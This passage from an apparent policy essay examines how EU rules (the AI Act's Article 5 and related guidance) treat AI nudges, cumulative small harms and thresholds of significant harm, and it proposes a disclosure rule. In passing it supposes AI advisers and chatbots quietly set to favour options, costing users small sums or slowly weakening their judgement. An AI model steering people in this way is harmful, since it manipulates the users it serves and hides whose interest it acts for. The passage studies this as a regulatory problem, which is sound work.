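Tailoring a nudge to a person can bring it under further rules, even if it isn't manipulative. A chatbot probably counts as a medical device if it reminds someone to take a particular drug because of their blood pressure, but probably not if it only gives a general daily tip about staying active. If the device falls into one of the higher risk classes, it is also high-risk under the AI Act, which requires testing, documentation and human oversight. European rules are therefore stricter for the nudges that respond most closely to a patient's condition, which are also the ones that could do the most good.

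### Small harms, often repeated

A threshold of significant harm can miss steering that harms people a little at a time. The Commission's guidelines partly address this, since authorities can consider cumulative effects and short-lived harm may count if it happens often. An assistant that costs someone €1 a day costs them €365 a year, which could matter a great deal to a person on a low income.

The guidelines offer less protection against small harms spread over many people. The number of people affected is relevant, but the Commission says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. A chatbot that costs each of ten million customers €2 a year takes €20 million a year in total, yet no customer suffers significant harm. The FTC's approach to unfairness would allow it to add those losses together. Other small effects are harder to count under any system. If an adviser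 slightly weakens someone's judgement every day, that person may have no single decision to complain about.

The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it would catch ordinary persuasion. Advertisers, charities and doctors try to change what people do, often by appealing to emotion, and few give opposing arguments equal time. If any small loss were enough to break the rule, a company could be fined up to 7% of its turnover for using an enthusiastic AI sales assistant. It might respond by removing useful reminders along with harmful ones.

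Article 5 uses more than harm to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which weakens this reply. An authority must also show that the system used a banned technique, and an honest advertisement doesn't use one. But the definitions of those techniques are so vague that the harm threshold provides much of the protection for ordinary persuasion. Lowering it safely would require defining more precisely what a system may not do.

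The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is drafted this way. It describes the sexual material that AI systems may not produce, and nobody has to prove significant harm in each case. Companies are also responsible for foreseeable misuse if they lack adequate safeguards. A similar rule for advisers could require them to disclose any option they have been set to favour, whatever the stakes. It would apply to both the fund chatbot and the coding agent, while an advertiser whose aim is already obvious would have nothing more to disclose. The rule might not change many decisions, since telling investors about the bank's interest made no measurable difference, but it would give investigators something definite to look for.
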